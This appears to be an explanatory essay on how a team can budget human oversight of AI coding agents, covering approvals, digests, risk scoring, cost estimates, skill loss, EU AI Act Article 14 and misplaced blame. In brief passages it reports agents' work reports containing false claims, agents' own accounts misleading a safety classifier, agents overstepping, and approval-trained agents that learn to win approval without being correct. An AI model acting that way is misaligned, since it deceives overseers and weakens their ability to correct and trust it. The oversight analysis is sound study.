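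If an action is easy to reverse, a person may not need to approve it at all. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and approving each one takes 20 seconds, or about 33 minutes in total. If three edits are wrong and reversing each one takes five minutes, the repairs take 15 minutes. With these figures, undoing mistakes is quicker than approving every edit as long as fewer than one edit in 15 is wrong.

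Most agent actions may be suitable for this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions. An AI model classified the actions, and it could not always tell real ones from simulated ones.

Undoing a mistake helps only if someone notices it before other work depends on it. A team can restore a deleted file from version control only if a copy was saved there. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks for unsaved changes before an agent runs a command that could discard them.

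### Digests and attached evidence

A digest collects messages that can wait and delivers them together. For the team's eight questions, this saves the operator 80 minutes of getting back into other work.

Delay limits the use of digests. If requests arrive evenly through the day, a daily digest delays them by an average of 12 hours, so a request that needs an answer within an hour shouldn't go into one. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* lists expected response time among the measures teams use to decide how to handle interruptions. For agents that run overnight, most of the delay makes no difference because the operator is asleep, but an agent that stops at 23:00 to ask a question sits idle for the rest of the night unless it has other work.

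A digest can also become another stream of messages that nobody has time to read. Bigtable's email alerts were less urgent than its pages, but there were so many that the team couldn't investigate them. Before adding a type of message to a digest, a team should ask what a reader would do differently after seeing it.

When an agent attaches evidence to its work, the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct what it did. In February 2026 Cursor announced agents that run the software they write, check their changes and demonstrate the result. An agent that updates a dependency could attach the installed version number, the test output and a list of the features that no test covers. The same idea works for permission requests. When an agent in the code editor Zed requests access beyond its sandbox, the user sees which privileges it needs and why.

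Evidence selected by an agent warrants some suspicion. In the earlier study of agents' work reports, more than a third of the reports contained a claim that was false or went beyond the record. Anthropic found that its classifier was worse at catching agents that overstepped when it also received the agents' messages and the results of their commands, possibly because an agent's account makes its actions sound reasonable. Such accounts may also influence human reviewers. Output directly from a test program is therefore better evidence than the agent's summary of it.

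A second AI system can check the work before a person does. OpenAI found that a reviewing model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run the code. Earlier attempts mostly gave the model only the changed lines and a little surrounding text.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February 2026 study examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

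Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would take less attention, because users would focus mainly on the work that needs it. Anthropic also gives two other possible explanations for the interruptions, that experienced users take on harder tasks and that Claude Code's default settings push new users towards approving each action.

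Interruptions are also weak evidence of monitoring. Users interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase as small, and even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

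Anthropic later expressed doubts about relying on this method in its account of how it contains its agents. It wrote that users have to be skilled and attentive enough to notice an agent going off course, and that this is much less likely to work with many agents at once. For example, an operator who is asleep while 20 agents run can't interrupt any of them. But the study supports Anthropic's advice that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, since many experienced users have stopped doing so.

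### Matching review to risk

Reviewing every action equally leaves less time to review the ones most likely to cause harm. The customers Vorwerck interviewed mostly use auto mode but make exceptions. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These exceptions are sensible because each concerns an action that reaches other people or a live system, though Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article.

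*Hedwig* describes a coding agent that adjusts its check-ins to each developer. Developers can set hard limits, which the program enforces. A statistical model scores other proposed actions using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer approved or rejected similar actions. In the demonstration, an action that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. One between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but the program flagged it for later inspection. The agent stopped for the developer's decision only when an action scored below 0.20.

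The middle band effectively sends moderately risky actions to a digest, which is a useful alternative to interrupting someone immediately or telling them nothing.

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks involving 11 file changes. They trained Hedwig on artificial decisions by a cautious or a permissive developer and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. A language model judged that the cautious developer should see four of the changes and the permissive developer none.

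| Developer | System | Check-ins | Necessary ones made |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None needed |

Hedwig made every necessary check-in but also some unnecessary ones, including four for a developer who wanted none. The researchers ran each condition only once and without real users, so the results illustrate the design but don't show that it saves attention.

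Learning from approvals has a more basic weakness, because careless approvals look like careful ones in the record. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which may help it tell the two apart, but a system that learned mainly from approvals could permanently allow the kinds of changes that developers approved out of fatigue. The team could reduce this risk by training the model only on decisions that someone had checked afterwards.

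A risk score can also measure the wrong thing. A small update is less likely to break the team's code than a major release, but it may still install a version with a known vulnerability. An automatic lookup in a vulnerability database can catch that with less human attention than a long review.

### An oversight budget for 20 agents

Google limits the number of incidents its on-call engineers handle according to how long each one takes. It found that an incident takes an average of six hours, including finding the cause and writing a report afterwards, so a 12-hour shift has room for at most two. Its engineers also spend no more than half their time on operational work, so that they have time to fix the causes of recurring problems.

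The team could draw up a similar budget for its 20 agents. The figures below are an illustration, not measurements, and several come from earlier examples:

| Work | Before, minutes a day | After, minutes a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approving 54 commands that copy updates to a review area, at 20 seconds each | 18 | 0 |
| Reading 12 alerts about retries and slow runs, at 2 minutes each | 24 | 0 |
| Working out what state the agents are in | 40 | 20 |
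| Answering questions | 120 | 35 |
| Reviewing nine updates before release | 135 | 90 |
| Dealing with one crash | 10 | 10 |
| Maintaining the rules and checking a sample of automatic decisions | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **347** | **175** |

A permission rule replaces the 54 approvals because copying an update to a review area is easy to undo. The alerts go to the log because they require no action. A clearer morning message halves the time the operator spends opening records.

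Five of the eight questions concern minor choices, which the agents now make themselves, adding a note that takes a minute to read. They send the other three with the relevant evidence, and each takes ten minutes instead of 15. Reviewing an update used to take 15 minutes. Six minor updates with test results attached now take five minutes each, while three major ones take 20, so the riskiest updates get more attention than before.

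The total falls from nearly six hours to just under three. The questions account for 85 of the 172 minutes saved, about twice as much as the approvals and alerts together. This saving depends on the agents correctly judging which choices are minor. If they could settle only two of the eight questions, the total would be 202 minutes.

Letting the agents choose also costs money. In the earlier library example, a wrong choice cost $20, and the agent was wrong 30% of the time, compared with 10% for the operator. Letting the agent make five such choices a night would therefore lose an extra $20 on average, but it would save 70 minutes of the operator's time, worth $70 at $60 an hour.

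If the changes take a developer five working days, the team recovers that time in about 14 working days. Just over half of the remaining 175 minutes goes to reviewing updates before release. That review keeps vulnerable versions out of the live product, so it should be the last item the team tries to cut.

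## Whether a safe system still needs human oversight

The team's release review protects its live product. The overnight run can do no serious harm as long as its isolation holds, so there is less reason to oversee it. Suppose a manager dislikes leaving the run unwatched and asks the operator to spend an hour each morning reading the agents' transcripts. Whether that makes sense depends partly on what else the operator could do with the hour.

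### The argument for cutting oversight

The case against reading the transcripts has four premises:

1. The overnight run is technically safe.
2. Attention is scarce, so an hour spent on one task is an hour taken from another.
3. Looking for failures in a technically safe system prevents little harm.
4. Attention should go where it prevents the most harm.

It follows that the operator should spend the hour on a system that can do more damage.

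The argument is strongest as a comparison of expected losses. Suppose the hour is enough to read all 20 transcripts. One run in 50 has a fault that will waste another $20 the next night, and the operator catches 80% of these faults. Meanwhile, another team in the company releases 12 updates a day that nobody reviews. The operator could review all 12 in the same hour and catch 80% of the vulnerable ones, each of which would otherwise cost the company $5,000. At the 2.46% rate that Singla and colleagues found, the hour prevents these average losses:

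- Reading transcripts: 20 × 0.02 × 0.8 × $20 = $6.40
- Reviewing updates: 12 × 0.0246 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $1,181

Reading the transcripts isn't worth the $60 that an hour of the operator's time costs, even if the operator has nothing better to do. Reviewing the updates would prevent more loss than reading the transcripts, even if a vulnerable release cost only $50.

The comparison holds only if the operator spends the hour on the other team's updates. If the operator starts more agents instead, the company saves none of the $1,181 and has more agents to oversee.

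### When the stated conditions change

The $6.40 does not account for the chance that the run has stopped being safe. If a colleague connected the isolated copies to a test database without realising that the live product also uses it, an agent could delete customers' data.

If an accident like this has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each night and would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $100 a night. If reading the transcripts would prevent half of these accidents, the hour is worth another $50, which brings its total value close to its $60 cost. Such an accident would happen about once in 27 years, so the team could not learn from experience whether the true chance was twice as high. Reviewing the other team's updates would still be the better use of the hour unless the nightly chance of an accident were above about one in 425.

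Cheaper methods could detect such a change. A program inside the isolated environment could try every night to reach the live product and alert someone only if it succeeded. It would test only the routes somebody had thought of, though, and a person might notice others. People discovered most of the silent failures in Wu's personal assistant while reading its output in the ordinary way, not while monitoring it for failures. A new connection would also probably affect all 20 agents, so reading one transcript a night could reveal it almost as well as reading them all, for $3 instead of $60.

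Knowing that conditions have changed may not be enough to prevent an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. The plane's computers normally stopped pilots from causing a stall, which happens when the nose is raised so far that the wings lose lift. This protection depended on airspeed sensors. When ice blocked them, the computers gave the pilots control without the protection, and an alarm alerted them to the change. One pilot pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and it hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

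### Harmless errors that accumulate

An agent that can't damage anything else can still ruin its own work. Suppose one agent spends several weeks rewriting an old program, and each night's work builds on the last. If each night carries a 1% chance of a mistake that no automatic check detects, the chance of at least one mistake in 60 nights is

1 − 0.99^60 = 45%

and the agent may have to redo everything it built on the mistake.

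Some of Anthropic's own staff have had to fix agents' work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On balance, they said its AI model, Claude, saved them time, but some spent much longer on tasks when they used it. They had to debug its code and, since they hadn't written it, work out how it functioned.

This is a good reason to check the rewrite regularly, but not every night. Suppose a check costs $15 and always finds a mistake if there is one, and each night built on a mistake wastes $20. If the operator checks every n nights, the average cost per night is roughly

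$15 / n + 0.01 × $20 × (n + 1) / 2

where (n + 1) / 2 is the average number of nights that a mistake wastes, including the night it happens. Checking every night costs $15.20 a night, and checking every 30 nights costs $3.60. The cheapest interval is about 12 nights, at $2.55. The operator should also use the check to ask whether anyone still wants the rewrite, because flawless work on an abandoned project is wasted too.

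### Operators who lose their skills

The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses. Elish cites the suggestion that lost skill was a main reason they failed to recover from the stall. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct response seemed to make things worse.

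Some of Anthropic's engineers worry about a similar loss of skills. One used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall details immediately when talking to colleagues, but now has to ask the AI. The company calls this a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people may lose by using it. Other engineers are unconcerned. One admits to losing skills but expects them to come back if needed, and another doubts that programmers will ever again work as they did before AI. These opinions come from people who volunteered to talk to their employer under their own names, and nobody tested their skills.

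*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians get worse at working without AI after using it. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI aid, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without the aid.

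A drop of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points). But the study didn't assign patients at random. The doctors may, for example, have used the aid on the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would have lowered the rate among the rest. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect in beginners. Those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, though the study covered only six doctors.

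The operator of a technically safe system never has only four minutes to prevent a crash, so one who is out of practice can take longer or ask a colleague. Lost skill matters more in the release review, which prevents harm and needs someone who can still tell good code from bad. Reading transcripts every morning would do little to preserve that ability, because watching an agent work isn't practice at doing the work. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally do a task themselves even when they know Claude could do it. Updating a library by hand for an hour each week would take the operator a fifth of the time the manager is asking for and probably preserve more skill.

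### Checks that share a blind spot

A team that removes human checks relies more on its automatic ones. Suppose three automatic checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. But if 5% of dangerous actions are a kind that none of the checks can detect, at least 5% get through, which is 50 times as many. Adding a fourth check that also can't detect those actions would barely reduce the number that get through.

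In a common-mode failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Elish points to Three Mile Island, where every safety system had at least one duplicate. When the main water supply to the steam generators stopped, a backup supply started automatically. But workers had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, so the water couldn't get through.

Adding a person helps only if that person notices problems that the automated reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught just 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. A different kind of automatic check, such as a lookup in a vulnerability database, may be more useful because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. People can contribute more by investigating the failures that got past every check and working out what they had in common.

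### Overseers worn down by their agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while also judging the agent's plan, its tools and the possible consequences of each action, from information that arrives faster than anyone can read it. As they rely on the agent more, they practise less and know less about what is going on.

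They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. A tired user tends to approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce agents that are better at getting approval without being any more correct. Their proposals fall into six groups. The examples below are theirs, while the effects on time are rough estimates:

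| Group | Example | Likely effect on reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | More time per decision |
| Decision design | The agent presents related changes as one batch | Less time |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Slightly more time |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI | Some time away from reviewing |
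| Scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks | More reviewers needed |
| Role design | Nobody approves work that they benefit from | Little change |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. They also concede that users may dislike designs that make them think harder.

The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on agents comes from interviews and personal accounts, and it has no data showing that the feedback loop is already happening. The broader claim that people lose skill and attention is better supported, though the colonoscopy results show how limited the direct measurements are.

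Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that better-trained agents will make oversight obsolete. They argue that agents serving many people with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes, and that training based on people's approvals reproduces those people's weaknesses. This is a strong argument against trusting an agent because of its training. It has less force against the overnight run, which is safe however badly the agents behave because they are isolated. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, and the hour the manager would spend reading transcripts would take attention away from those decisions.

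### What EU law asks

The law may require a company to keep some oversight whatever its calculations show. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and some that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Agents that update software libraries would usually fall outside these categories.

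The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to it must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the article seems to allow a design with strict limits, a stop button and checks on a sample of the work.

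Knowing about automation bias may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer that gives a reviewer 300 cases a day can cause over-reliance even if the provider has explained the risk well.

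Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. For machinery, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

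The EU blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, which are meant to show companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

### False security and misplaced blame

A requirement for human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green examined 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some policies restricted fully automated decisions, some insisted on human discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise, because they often defer to algorithms that are wrong and override ones that are right.

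In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the software was good enough to use at all.

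Green's evidence predates today's agents and mostly concerns decisions about people, such as whether to detain them. Not all of it is negative, as one study found that child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green's warning still applies to the team. If its manager defends a risky system by saying that a person must approve every command, but that person approves nearly all of them, the approvals make the system look safer than it is.

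Human oversight may also determine who gets the blame when a system fails. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the impact, and the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. A preliminary federal report found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

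The driver was supposed to be watching, so not all of the blame was misplaced. Elish's few cases also can't show how often operators are blamed too much, and blame sometimes falls elsewhere. After a radiation machine called the Therac-25 overdosed patients in the 1980s, newspapers blamed its software. But a company can benefit from an approval step that catches nothing, because the log will show that an employee approved the request. If the company wants to hold reviewers responsible, it should give them enough time and information to judge each request, and the authority to refuse it.

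### Which checks to remove and which to keep

The team can remove a check if the failures it is meant to catch would do little harm and would soon be noticed anyway, provided that nobody relies on the check as proof of safety. For example, the team can stop requiring approval for commands that copy updates to a review area, because the copies are easy to undo and the release review comes later. It can also drop the manager's hour of reading transcripts once the team tests the isolation every night and the operator reads one transcript.

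A check that catches almost nothing may still be unsafe to remove. If tired users approve nearly every request to send code outside the company, dropping the approval step would take away a weak safeguard without replacing it. Before removing that step, the team should forbid the action or find a more reliable reviewer.

Where a missed failure would be serious or hard to reverse, the team should keep the check and make it cheaper. The same is true if the law requires the check. Planted faults can show where to save time. Suppose reviewers catch 16 of 20 vulnerable versions planted in the release review, and an automatic database lookup catches 15 of those 16. Having people look for vulnerabilities then prevents only one more release in 20 that would do harm. At the rates used above, that is worth

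0.05 × 0.0246 × $5,000 = $6.15

per update, while a ten-minute review costs $10. Twenty planted faults are too few to settle the matter, but if a larger test agreed, the lookup could take over the search for known vulnerabilities. Reviewers could then spend their time on whether the update would break the product, which the database can't tell them.
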